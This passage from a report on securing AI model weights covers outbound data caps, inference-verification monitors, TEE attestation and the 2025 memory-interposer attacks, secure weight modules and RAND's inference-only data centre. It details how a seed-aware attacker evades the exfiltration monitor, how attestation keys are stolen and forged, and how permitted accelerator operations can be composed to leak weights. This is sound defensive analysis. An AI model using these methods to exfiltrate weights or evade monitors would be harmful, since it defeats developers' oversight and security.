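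Brown and colleagues estimate the thief's chance of success as (1 − p)^T, where p is the chance of detection per day and T is the number of days. If p is 1 per cent, a 12-day theft succeeds 89 per cent of the time and a three-year theft about once in 110,000 attempts. The three-year estimate is too low because the formula treats each day as an independent chance of detection. An intruder who goes unnoticed for a month has probably found a blind spot that will still be there in the second month.

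### Checking that replies are genuine

A busy public service can't have a low cap on its output, but it can make stolen data harder to hide in each reply. Inference software chooses each token by combining the model's probabilities with random numbers calculated from a starting value called a seed. The prompt, weights and seed therefore determine the choice, apart from rounding differences. If a compromised server picks a different token to carry a stolen bit, anyone who repeats the calculation will see the mismatch.

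*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* turns this into a monitoring system. A trusted gateway logs every prompt, reply and seed, and an isolated verification server recalculates a random sample. Checking a reply takes less computing time than generating it, because the server has the whole text and can process all positions at once. At each position, the server works out which tokens the model could have produced, allowing for rounding errors. If there is only one, the choice carries no information, and if there are two, it carries at most one bit. In the paper's tests, about 2 per cent of positions allowed more than one token. With two options at each of those, a thief would get at most 0.02 bits per token on average, compared with about 17 bits for a free choice among 100,000 tokens.

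The measured bound for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, was below 0.5 per cent of the information that unchecked replies could carry. At that rate, stealing a terabyte model through a service that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. The share of honest tokens that the system would flag is less certain. The abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10^-2, while the introduction gives 10^-2 per cent, which is a hundred times lower. The higher rate would mean about five false flags in every 500-token reply, and the lower rate about one in every twenty such replies.

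The bound holds only if the log is complete, the attacker can neither predict which replies the verifier will check nor influence the random numbers, and nothing leaks through the timing of replies. The verification server needs its own copy of the weights, so it belongs inside the boundary. Because it needs to send out little more than a verdict, its cap can be much lower than that of the service it checks.

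A monitor that flags single tokens also needs a rule for when to raise the alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found that between 41 and 87 per cent of honest replies contained at least one mismatch, depending on the model. Its monitor therefore keeps a running score that starts at one, rises when a reply contains a mismatch that rounding is unlikely to explain, and falls slightly otherwise. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 200. This rule keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 per cent, however long the monitor runs, as long as the prompts, model and software stay like those used to calibrate it.

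The results depended heavily on whether the attacker knew the seed. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested four models, with 1,000 simulated streams of 250 replies for each setting. When the attacker didn't know the seed, the monitor caught every stream, typically within 6 to 14 replies. An attacker who knew the seed could confine the changes to places where ordinary rounding errors are common. The monitor still caught every such stream on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token, but it caught none on Qwen3-30B-A3B, even at 0.030 bits per token, the highest rate tried on that model.

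At that rate, a service producing a million tokens a second would leak just under 4 kB/s. Stealing a terabyte of weights would take about eight years, or about six months after 16-fold compression, and longer if the thief received only some of the replies. Leaking a 256-bit key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or 17 replies of 500 tokens. As Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge, the monitor slows the theft of weights considerably but doesn't stop small secrets from leaking.

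They also compared their monitor with the token classifier from the earlier paper. The classifier missed every attack by an attacker without the seed and raised false alarms on nearly all honest streams. But the earlier paper had deliberately left open how to combine evidence from many tokens, so for the comparison they added a rule that raised an alarm at the first token classed as dangerous. The poor results are therefore stronger evidence against that rule than against the information bound.

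This check, like the known-answer tests for the inference engine, does not require anyone to specify what a good reply is. A certificate could state a leakage bound in bits per token for a named model running on named chips and software. Changing the model, chips or software would require a new calibration, and a change in what customers ask might too.

### Copying and imitating

All these measures make it harder to move the weights out. They do much less to stop distillation, which trains another model on the replies and so requires useful answers, not the weights themselves.

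At 10 kB/s, copying out a terabyte of weights takes three years, but sending out a billion tokens of the model's answers takes a little over two days. That is far more text than many fine-tuning datasets contain. The verification server would pass all of those answers because the model wrote them.

According to Brown and colleagues, models that outsiders have trained in this way to imitate the original usually perform much worse than it does, though how much worse depends on the task and on the imitator's computing power and starting model. The same review mentions cases in which outsiders worked out some of a model's parameters from ordinary queries, including the complete final layer of one model, without compromising a server or hiding anything in the replies. The 2^b limit covers such cases, since the replies still contain a limited number of bits, but the fraction that matters to a thief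 may be small.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* states that distillation needs an entirely different set of defences. The SL5 draft lists a model's outputs among the assets to protect because others could use them for distillation. In the draft's main scenario, the outputs stay on an internal network, so only insiders and intruders can collect them, whereas anyone who pays for a public service can collect its outputs.

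A certificate for an outbound cap should therefore state that the cap limits copying of the weights and that the certificate does not cover imitation of the model. Otherwise, a buyer could easily conclude that the model cannot be extracted.

### Permitted calls that combine badly

Permitted outputs can also leak secrets from hardware security modules, the sealed devices that guard keys for banks and other companies. Around 2000, Mike Bond and other researchers at the University of Cambridge showed that an attacker could obtain secret keys from several such devices without opening them, by sending a series of commands that the devices were designed to accept. For example, a command for backing up a key and a command for decrypting data can be harmless separately but dangerous together if the device doesn't keep track of what each key is for.

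IBM's 4758 was one of the affected devices, although it had a Level 4 certificate under the FIPS standard of the time. The certificate was accurate, but it covered only the hardware and its basic firmware, and the failure was in the banking software that accepted the commands.

A services table makes this kind of mistake more likely because it leads testers to check one row at a time. A device with 100 commands has a million possible sequences of three and a trillion of six, before counting different inputs. For cryptographic devices, engineers can write down exactly what each command does and have a program search for dangerous combinations. They can't do this for "continue this text", because nobody can state in advance what a thousand replies will reveal when combined. The SL5 draft warns of similar combinations of authorised operations on AI chips.

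The cap counts bytes, so the order of the requests doesn't affect the total that leaves. A rule about content, such as "no reply may reveal a row of the weights", would not give this protection, because many permitted replies could each reveal a little of the row.

### A narrower interface

Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a "tamper-proof secure weight module" eighth among priorities in AI security. This specialised device would protect weights against theft or misuse, but it would still need an interface. To resist extraction, the interface would give each user only the output their task requires. The SL5 draft and the 2025 verification paper propose measures that could form part of such an interface. The table lists these measures with their likely drawbacks.

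| Measure | What it restricts | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Return text without the model's probabilities | Precise measurements that help outsiders reconstruct or imitate the model | Customers can't see how confident the model was, and some research methods stop working |
| Don't let users choose the seed, and limit other sampling settings | Hidden messages in the choice of tokens, and varied samples for imitators | Harder to repeat an experiment or adjust how varied the replies are |
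| Pad replies to standard lengths and send them at a steady pace | Messages hidden in length and timing | Slower replies and wasted bandwidth |
| Allow one reply per logged request | Data sent out without a request | No agents that report back on their own initiative |
| Remove the written reasoning | Total volume, and some of the best material for imitators | Users can't follow how the model reached its answer |
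| Set a quota for each verified customer | Total volume and imitation | No anonymous use, and trouble for large customers |

As with the filter for secret strings, an ordinary program outside the model can enforce most of these rules. A tester can ask for probabilities and check that the request is refused, or send one request and check that only one reply comes back.

Narrowing the interface further makes the claim stronger but the model less useful. A device that answers each question with yes or no releases at most one bit per answer, as long as the timing is fixed. At a thousand answers a second, it would leak at most 125 bytes a second, so leaking a terabyte would take about 250 years. Such a device could screen documents or check proofs, but it couldn't write a program. Most developers want models that can write programs, so their interfaces will have to let much more through.

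The quota is the hardest of these rules to set. A tester can confirm that no account gets more than a million tokens a day, but an imitator might open a thousand accounts, so the quota is only as effective as the developer's checks on its customers' identities. Nobody knows how many answers are too few to train a useful imitation. The number probably falls as the imitators' own models improve, because a stronger model has less to learn, so a fixed quota could protect less each year.

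## Protected execution on existing AI chips and the evidence it produces

A cap on outgoing data doesn't stop someone who can read the weights in a server's memory and carry them out another way. Many servers and AI chips already have a feature meant to prevent anyone from reading them there, called a trusted execution environment (TEE). The hardware sets aside part of the machine for one program, keeps all other software, including the operating system, out of that program's memory, and disables the debugging tools that could watch it run. The hardware has to enforce this protection because an intruder with administrator rights could switch off protection enforced by software.

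A TEE can also produce an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the hardware and the code it has loaded. Someone can check the signature remotely without trusting the machine's administrator, so an attestation might serve as evidence for a certificate.

Intel sells two kinds of TEE. SGX protects a single program, and TDX protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. AMD's SEV-SNP also protects virtual machines, and Nvidia has added similar protection to its GPUs. The protection seems to slow computation only slightly. Nvidia claims that models on its Blackwell chips run at up to 98 per cent of their unprotected speed. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked this approach, known as confidential computing, fourth among priorities for AI security.

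### One request, step by step

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a reference design for running a model inside TEEs on a cloud provider's machines. Before the service starts, the developer encrypts the weights and puts the file in ordinary storage. A key management system (KMS) holds the decryption key and releases it only under a written policy. The developer also prepares the program that will run in the TEE and computes its measurement, a fingerprint like the one for a weights file. The service then works as follows:

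1. The server starts the program inside the TEE. The program creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware measures the program and signs a document that contains the measurement and the public key. This step relies on the chip maker, whose hardware must measure correctly and keep its signing key secret.
2. The program sends the document to the KMS, which checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved ones. This step relies on the KMS software and on everyone who can change the list.
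3. The KMS encrypts the weights' key with the program's public key and sends it back. The provider's own software carries the message but can't read it, as long as the encryption is sound and the private key stays in the TEE.
4. The program decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted channel. This step relies on the protection of both processors and on the program itself, which can read the weights and must do nothing with them except run the model.
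5. A customer's software checks the attestation and encrypts a question with the program's public key. The program decrypts it, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer. This step relies on the customer's software doing the check properly.

The first four steps happen when the service starts, and later requests need only the fifth. In a simpler version, the provider decrypts the questions before passing them on. The customer then has to trust the provider, but the weights are just as safe.

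The KMS deserves as much scrutiny as the chip. If it is a standard service in the developer's cloud account, an intruder who takes over that account can add himself to the KMS's access policy and decrypt the stored weights outside any TEE. Running the KMS on the developer's own machine avoids this, but the developer then has to write the code that checks attestations, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn is easy to get wrong. The KMS can also run inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 as effectively calling for this, but it is awkward because some TEEs can't keep a key when the power goes off.

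The developer also needs to remove the measurements of flawed versions from the approved list. If the developer replaces a flawed program but leaves its measurement on the list, an attacker can start the old version, obtain a genuine attestation, receive the key and then exploit the flaw.

The hardware measures the compiled program, but a tester reads the source code, so the tester needs a way to confirm that the two match. With reproducible builds, everyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file, so a laboratory can examine the source, compile it, and compare the result with the measurement in the attestation. The program also suits certification fairly well because it only loads and runs models, and the same version can serve many of them. But it typically includes an operating system kernel and large AI software libraries, and a flaw in any of these could expose the weights.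 Few such programs would be small enough to meet the requirement set by Anderson's panel.

### What an attestation proves

If the chip's signing key is still secret and the chip measures programs correctly, an attestation proves that the chip loaded a program with a given fingerprint in a given configuration. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, says that attestation proves "what code was loaded, not that the code is correct".

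The configuration matters as much as the program. According to ACM Queue, Nvidia's H100 GPU has three modes, with protection on, off, or set for developers' tools, and the attestation shows when the developers' mode is active. A KMS that checked only the program's fingerprint might release the key to a machine open to debugging.

An attacker who exploits a bug after a program has loaded doesn't change the program's measurement. In its software release notes, Nvidia recommends attesting regularly. This would reveal that someone had restarted the machine with different code, but not that someone had taken control of the approved code.

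An attestation also does not necessarily identify the model. Because the program is a general-purpose loader, its fingerprint is the same whichever weights it loads. To tie the evidence to a particular model, the loader would have to check the fingerprint of the weights and include it in what the hardware signs. Even then, the attestation would identify the weights file but would not show how the model behaves.

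An attestation can't show that the hardware is intact, because the hardware itself produces the attestation. If a chip's signing key has leaked, its attestations look the same as those from an intact chip.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three interposer attacks on TEEs. An interposer is a small circuit board placed between a server's memory modules and the rest of the machine. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses one that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. It can redirect protected memory addresses, which lets an attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents (The Hacker News, 2025). WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, targets Intel's SGX. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the interposers in these two attacks at $50 to $1,000.

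*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American team extended its work to DDR5, the newer type of server memory. The team built its set-up from second-hand equipment for under $1,000, although earlier research had put the cost at about $170,000.

| Attack | Memory | Protection defeated | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Sensitive data, and the ability to corrupt or replay protected memory |
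| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Protected data from memory |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and through them Nvidia's GPU attestation | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside a protected AMD virtual machine |

All three attacks require physical access to a server. OC1, RAND's weakest class of attacker, could afford the equipment but lacks an on-site technician's access to the building.

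*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the way current server chips encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer without the key can still recognise repetitions. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers varied the encryption at every write and resisted this kind of attack. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel changed the method to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Even a small modern language model wouldn't fit in 512 megabytes. Intel has indicated that a software update can't fix the encryption engine, so the weakness will probably last until new chips replace the current ones.

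None of the three teams tried to copy a large model's weights. Unmitigated Risk, a personal blog, lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights by observing ciphertexts, but gives no details of the model. The stolen attestation keys are the bigger worry for a developer. With such a key, the TEE.fail team could sign statements that any program was running inside a genuine TEE. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, the team forged a TDX attestation with nonsensical measurements that passed at Intel's highest trust level. Chuang and colleagues also presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran AI programs without protection while passing Nvidia's checks.

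Guards at the developer's data centre don't prevent this attack, because the thief can extract a key from any suitable server, including one bought for the purpose. If the KMS accepts every chip with a valid signature from Intel, it may send the weights' key to the thief's machine. The thief still needs the encrypted weights, but this design keeps them in ordinary storage. The best available defence is probably for the KMS to accept only specific chips that the developer knows are in guarded buildings. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services, which often let strangers supply the machines, are adopting such lists or checking machines' locations.

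### Attacks outside the vendors' threat model

Intel and AMD did not dispute the results. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope and lists the affected platforms as fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigation because its SEV-SNP threat model excludes physical attacks. AMD gave the same reason in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a notice that credits members of the Battering RAM team.

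This position is consistent, since AMD had published the exclusion in advance. It also has some engineering merit, because guarded data centres make physical attacks harder. But it undermines a common reason for buying the technology. A developer that rents servers may want a TEE because it doesn't trust the cloud provider, whose technicians can open the machines. The exclusion puts the provider's staff and guards back in the trusted computing base.

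*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that extracts the secret root seed behind the chip's attestation key. Anyone who has the seed can presumably sign false attestations in the chip's name. A certificate that relied only on guarded buildings would not cover this kind of attack.

The vendors also exclude some attacks that aren't physical. AMD's notice *TDXRay*, about a research paper of the same name, covers methods that let the host trace which parts of memory a protected virtual machine uses. AMD places all these methods outside its threat model and advises programmers to write code whose timing doesn't depend on secrets.

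The exclusions are public but easy to miss. AMD lists its exclusions in a table in a technical paper, and Nvidia covers its own in a section on out-of-scope threats in its white paper on the Hopper chips. A news article on TEE.fail, mirrored by Wombatech (2025), describes exaggerated promises and misconceptions among companies that use TEEs. A buyer who reads only that a TEE keeps weights secret "from the cloud provider" will probably assume that this includes the provider's technicians.

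A certificate should state its exclusions in the claim itself. An honest claim might be that no software on the host, including software run by the provider's administrators, can read the weights as long as the chips are on a stated list and in a stated mode. The certificate would also state the assumption that nobody attaches equipment to the machines, name the standard that the site's guards and locks meet, and list the side channels the claim doesn't cover. FIPS 140-3 is more helpful here because buyers can at least tell from a module's level how much physical protection it has.

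Such a claim also lets testers compare the KMS's list of accepted chips with an inventory of the building, and check that the KMS refuses a genuine attestation from a chip that isn't on the list.

### The draft SL5 requirements and the chips on sale

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues covers more physical attacks. It calls for AI accelerators (GPUs and other chips built for AI) to protect the weights even when the attacker controls the host server, intercepts data on the cables or attacks the chip itself. The main requirements are listed below next to what Nvidia offers.

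| Draft requirement for accelerators | Nvidia's current protection |
|---|---|
| The chip itself keeps the host out of its memory, and no administrator can override this | The host can't read GPU memory in protected mode, but on Blackwell this depends on the CPU's TEE |
| The chips encrypt everything they send one another, and authenticate one another without the host's help | Rack-wide protection on the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 |
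| The chip runs only signed code, including the small programs that do the arithmetic | On Blackwell, code verification also depends on the CPU's TEE |
| Tamper protection covers the computing cores and memory, wherever data is unencrypted | Outside the threat model |
| The chip has a built-in identity key, a key store closed to the host, and remote attestation | Attestation rooted in the hardware |

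TEE.fail could affect Nvidia's GPUs without touching one because the GPUs' protection depends on the CPU. If the CPU's attestation is false, the CPU program that is supposed to guard the GPU may not be running in a TEE. Under the SL5 draft, the accelerator would enforce its own rules and the CPU would only pass on encrypted data.

A model spread over several chips also needs encrypted links between them, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave out of scope. Nvidia lists only one protected mode for Blackwell in the software release that recommends regular attestation, and that mode gives a virtual machine a single GPU. The Rubin generation's rack-wide encryption runs at close to unencrypted speed, according to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*. That encryption would meet much of the need for protected links if the model fits in one rack, but a larger model would also need protected links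 between racks.

Tamper protection is the largest gap. The accelerator has to hold the weights unencrypted while it computes, so the draft extends protection to the computing cores and memory and suggests that a chip might erase its secrets when it detects an attack. QASM does this for a small box that holds keys. Doing it for tens of thousands of hot, powerful chips that technicians often replace is much harder, and a false alarm could halt a training run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also lists tamper protection against well-resourced attackers as an open challenge.

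According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's conditions for relying on TEEs at SL4 and SL5 include protection against physical attack. A commercial TEE does not meet this condition on its own, but it is still a valuable layer inside a guarded building.

The draft tells developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, checking that the host can't read protected memory, that attestations are valid, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. These are sensible tests with clear right answers, much like those for a cryptographic module. But they wouldn't find a backdoor added to a few chips outside the sample, or one that responds only to a secret command. The draft therefore also asks chip makers to guard against tampering during design and manufacture, though the buyer can't easily check that they have.

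Independent researchers have found Nvidia's system hard to examine. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) notes that only one component, the GPU's kernel module, is open source, and offers reasoned speculation about some of the others. A later study, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, calls the system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Both teams reported security findings to Nvidia. A certification laboratory could ask for the confidential design documents and source code, as laboratories do for cryptographic modules, but Nvidia would have to agree.

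Developers can't add the missing features themselves. Thiergart and colleagues warn that customers have to influence a chip while the vendor is still planning its architecture. They say it is an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

### Permitted operations in the wrong order

An attacker may be able to misuse approved programs even when all code must be signed. An accelerator typically runs a model as a long series of small operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers or copying a block of memory, and the host tells it which to run next. In a composition attack, a compromised host arranges permitted operations so that together they release data that none would release by itself. Bond's attacks on banking devices worked in the same way.

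An attacker who controls the host could extract model weights using only programs with valid signatures. Suppose a table of weights has the rows (2, 5) and (7, 1). Multiplying it by the input (1, 0) gives (2, 7), which is the table's first column, and the input (0, 1) gives the second. This is normally harmless because the result stays in the accelerator and feeds into the model's next layer. But if the host can follow the multiplication with another permitted operation that encrypts a result and sends it to a customer, an attacker who also poses as the customer receives a column of the weights. A table with 10,000 columns would take 10,000 such requests.

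Thiergart and colleagues know of no current product that prevents composition attacks, and suggest two approaches. The first comes from Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that leaves the CPU out of the trusted computing base and has the accelerator control its own memory. Its firmware also attests the sequence of tasks. If the approved sequence includes all the model's layers before any output, the accelerator will not send out the result of the first multiplication. The approval must also specify which memory each operation reads and writes. Otherwise the host could run the approved sequence on the wrong data.

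The second approach is to combine many operations into one larger program, known as a fused kernel, and verify that neither the kernel nor any combination of approved kernels leaks the weights. The host can't interrupt a fused kernel to collect an intermediate result, and fewer kernels mean fewer combinations to check. A developer could do this without the chip maker's help, whereas checking sequences in firmware requires the chip maker to add the check. But large kernels are harder to write and verify. A frontier model also runs across many chips, so no single kernel can contain the whole calculation, and the steps between chips still need checking.

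A laboratory could test either approach by acting as a compromised host, submitting the approved operations out of order or with altered memory addresses, and checking that each attempt is refused. The draft leaves open whether either approach is practical for training, fine-tuning, interpretability research or even inference. An approved sequence for inference has to allow for replies of different lengths and for models that use different parts of their network for different tokens. In training and research, each change to the calculation would need a new approved sequence or a newly verified kernel.

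## Devices and data centres built only for inference

A general-purpose accelerator is hard to certify because it has to run any program its owner writes. Two proposals from 2026 restrict the hardware to inference. One is a sealed device that holds a model's weights and can only run that model, and the other is a whole data centre with the same restriction. Both are meant to be simple enough to specify, but they rule out much of what a developer does with AI chips.

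### The secure weight module

The device, which Gekker and colleagues call a secure weight module (SWM), would do all its computation inside a tamper-resistant boundary. Its on-chip memory would have two parts. One would store the weights and accept them only once, and the other would hold the prompt, the intermediate results and the reply. Fixed pathways between the two would keep the weights out of the second part.

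The weights still have to reach the circuits that do the arithmetic. In one plausible layout, wires run from the weight store to the multipliers and from the multipliers to the working memory. No wire runs directly from the store to the working memory, so a bug in the control logic can't copy a row of weights into a reply. To prevent composition attacks, the device also has to hold back every result until the model's last layer has run. The host would send only a prompt, and the hardware would fix the order of operations.

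The SWM would have no operating system, drivers or hypervisor (the software that divides a machine into virtual ones). Gekker and colleagues contrast this with TEEs, where even the most advanced set-ups depend on dozens of components, any of which could expose the weights if an attacker took it over. Different parts of the SWM chip would also take turns on shared connections at set times, so that the timing of one part reveals nothing about another. A separate integrity monitor would raise a fault if the chip performed an invalid operation, which is realistic only because the list of valid operations is short.

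A services table for the device might need just four rows: load weights, answer a prompt, report status and erase. The security claim would cover only custody of the weights. The extraction-resistant interface has to limit how much the replies reveal.

### The case for a proof

Gekker and colleagues think formal verification is probably impractical for ordinary processors, which have billions of transistors and complicated internal designs. They call an inference chip with a constrained instruction set "potentially more tractable".

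Repetition explains the difference better than size does, because an SWM that could run a frontier model would have billions of transistors too. An accelerator consists largely of thousands of copies of the same multiply-and-add circuit, and a proof about one copy applies to all of them. Chip makers have routinely proved arithmetic circuits correct since the 1990s, when Intel's Pentium turned out to get some divisions wrong. An SWM could also leave out guessing which instruction will come next and sharing memory between programs, which account for much of a general-purpose processor's complexity.

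The property to prove could be non-interference for everything except the text of the reply. For a given prompt and reply length, the weights shouldn't affect the memory addresses used, the timing or the status messages. A verification tool could prove this without testing any weight files, by showing that no signal from the weight store influences the circuits that choose addresses and timing.

Many current models would break this rule. A "mixture of experts" model sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, and the weights determine which ones, so the pattern of memory access depends on the weights. The designers would have to hide the pattern with dummy accesses, accept a small leak, or support only simpler models.

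It's also unclear how simple the device would be. Gekker and colleagues describe it in one place as fixed-function hardware, in another as a chip with a limited set of instructions, and in a third as "effectively a full GPU" in an enclosure that permits only inference. The argument for verification is strong for fixed-function hardware but weak for an enclosed GPU.

### Fitting a large model inside

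On-chip memory is scarce. Nvidia's H100 has 50 megabytes of shared cache, and even Cerebras's processor, which takes up a whole silicon wafer, has only 44 gigabytes. Storing the weights of a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter would take 46 of those wafers. An SWM would therefore have to join many chips with protected links or keep the encrypted weights in separate memory and decrypt them as they enter the chip.

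*Tessera* (2026) is a design of the second kind for small accelerators in devices outside data centres. Its encryption hides the weights but does not detect changes to them. Someone who can write to the memory could therefore flip bits in the encrypted data and corrupt the decrypted weights in a controlled way. A few flipped bits can make a network misclassify chosen inputs. The paper suggests adding a tree of fingerprints. The chip would fingerprint each block of weights, then fingerprint groups of fingerprints, and so on up to a single value kept in a protected area. Any change to the weights would then cause a mismatch, and the hardware would stop.

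The phrase "write-once" also needs a definition. If it means once in the device's life, a developer would have to replace every module for each new model. A more practical definition would require the store to lock after loading and accept a new model only after a complete erasure. A tester could check this by trying to load a second model before and after erasing the first.

The device also can't be completely unchangeable, because Gekker and colleagues want it to support secure patches, firmware updates and key rotation. A malicious update could invalidate everything a proof had established, so the update mechanism needs as much scrutiny as the weight store.

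*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes a more extreme option, in which the manufacturer builds the weights permanently into the chip's transistors. An intruder couldn't alter them, and there would be no decryption key to steal. But the factory would receive the weights as part of the chip's design, and someone with a stolen chip and a good microscope might be able to read them. The developer might also have a better model by the time the chips arrived.

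### Tamper resistance against states

According to Gekker and colleagues, FIPS 140-3 is a starting point for the enclosure, but its designers did not explicitly consider attacks by states. Even Level 4 does not specify the attacker's budget. An OC5 attacker with a billion dollars could obtain several identical devices and practise on them for years before attacking the target. Gekker and colleagues therefore want a stricter specification that covers intrusion detection, erasure, hardened enclosures and resistance to sophisticated physical, electromagnetic and power-analysis attacks. *Tessera* excludes power and electromagnetic measurements from its threat model, which is reasonable for a consumer device but not for an SWM.

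Hardware security modules already combine a sealed case with secret keys, but the chips inside them are fairly simple. Enclosing a whole accelerator is harder for several reasons:

- **Heat:** A key-storage device produces little heat, so its maker can embed it in solid resin. A large AI chip uses about 1,000 watts, and the metal or coolant that removes the heat has to pass through the tamper-detecting envelope.
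- **Power supply:** Revealing changes in power consumption are much harder to smooth out at 1,000 watts than at ten.
- **Erasure:** Overwriting 200 gigabytes of weights at 8 terabytes a second takes 25 milliseconds, and an attacker might cut the power first. Erasing only a key, as QASM does, avoids this, but the chip then has to decrypt the weights every time it reads them.
- **Repairs:** Technicians can't open a sealed module to replace a faulty part, so they would have to discard the whole unit.

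Attackers would probably look for the key that decrypts the weights rather than try to measure a trillion weights one by one through the power supply, so that key should have the strongest protection.

Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against states will take 18 months to four years to develop. If work had begun in July 2026, when Gekker and colleagues published their agenda, it would finish between January 2028 and July 2030. The SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 falls within this range, but the firms may be optimistic about a product they hope to sell. Their estimate also excludes the accelerator and interface that the complete module would need. Gekker and colleagues expect that module to be several years from production.

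Despite its high rank for importance, the SWM scored only 0.03 for cost-effectiveness in the agenda, compared with 2.29 for a shared library of security guidance. The score divides a project's importance by the effort it needs and by the number of similar projects (plus one), so the SWM's low score mostly reflects the work it would take. Performance is another obstacle. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the module should lose less than about 10 per cent of performance, and they expect the inference chip to be more of a bottleneck than the security features.

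### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND applies the same idea to a whole data centre. Its secure inference data centre (SIDC) would run trained models within strict internal partitions, which RAND calls realms, connected by one-way links and formally verified protocols. In RAND's "concept-to-circuit" method, designers start from the purpose of the site, include only the features that purpose requires, and use formal methods for the components that need high assurance.

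*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) appears to present an earlier stage of this work. Comer is at RAND, and the slides date from March, five months before the report. The slides use STPA, a method developed at MIT for analysing accidents before they happen. Analysts using STPA start with the losses that must not occur, such as the theft of a model, and then look for actions by people or machines that could lead to them. Many security reviews instead list known threats and add a control against each one.

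Comer and Young first listed the steps an AI data centre must carry out and sketched a generic architecture. They then removed every step and feature that wasn't needed, set rules for the people and machines in charge of the remaining steps, and repeated the process in more detail.

A management controller lets an administrator restart a server remotely. In a review of this kind, reviewers would check whether any necessary step depends on the controller, whereas in an ordinary review they would keep it and add passwords and monitoring. If the site can wait for a technician to restart the server, the designers can remove the controller, and a tester only has to confirm that it is missing. Comer and Young conclude that adding controls to general-purpose equipment has "limited upside".

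They settled on five design decisions. The table sets out the likely consequences of each for testers and users.

| Decision | Benefit for a tester | Cost for users and operators |
|---|---|---|
| Service may be slow and intermittent | Staff can stop the site for an inspection or repair | Answers may arrive late |
| Fixed software, no networking | One version to examine and no remote login to attack | New models and security fixes take longer to install |
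| Custom, special-purpose design | Few unused features | Higher price and fewer suppliers |
| Restricted physical inputs | A short list of deliveries to check | Spare parts take longer to arrive |
| Few people on site | Fewer people to vet and watch | Broken machines stay broken for longer |

The slides say "no networking", whereas RAND's August report includes one-way links. Either the design changed or the slides meant only ordinary, two-way networks.

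### One-way links

A data diode is a connection that can carry data in only one direction. A typical one has a light source at one end of a glass fibre and a light sensor at the other. A hacked computer at the sensor end can't send data back through the fibre because that end has no light source. A tester can confirm this by looking at the parts, without examining any software.

The simplest arrangement has only an inbound link. Srinivasan and Vasu (2026), in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, propose a terminal that runs a model locally and receives new data by broadcast or through a certified diode. The terminal has no return path to any outside network, so an attacker might take it over with malicious data but couldn't use the link to send the weights out. Someone could still steal the terminal. Srinivasan and Vasu have applied for a patent on the design, so they have an interest in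 its success.

Because a data centre has to send answers to people elsewhere, it also needs an outbound link. If two diodes point in opposite directions, an attacker could send commands through one and receive stolen data through the other, so the security depends on what lies between them.

Suppose a request enters an intake realm and passes through a diode to the realm that holds the model, and the reply passes through a second diode to a release realm. An attacker who takes over the intake software still cannot send data out from there. The release realm receives nothing directly from outside, so the attacker can reach it only by first corrupting the model's realm. The release realm can also check the format of each reply and enforce the outbound cap. RAND's layout may differ, but any layout with traffic in both directions needs a checkpoint of this kind.

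One-way links make routine work harder because the receiver can't report errors to the sender. Sending two terabytes of weights in packets of 1,000 bytes takes two billion packets. If one packet in a million is lost, the copy will be missing about 2,000. Sending everything twice reduces the expected number of missing packets to 0.002, provided that the losses are independent. Checking the weights' fingerprint would reveal any remaining error, but somebody outside would then have to repeat the transmission or deliver a drive.

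The protocols between realms determine which messages may pass and in what order. For example, a protocol might allow exactly one reply of up to 500 tokens for each numbered request. A proof could cover every possible sequence of messages, but it wouldn't rule out stolen data hidden in the wording of a permitted reply.

### What formal verification has achieved

The best-known verified system is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart). In 2009 a team at the Australian research institute NICTA completed a machine-checked proof that its 8,700 lines of C code match their specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took some 20 person-years, of which about nine went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse.

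At 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, verifying a million lines would take more than 1,200 person-years, even if effort grew only in proportion to code size. Formal verification therefore suits a system like RAND's, in which most of the security claim depends on a few small components.

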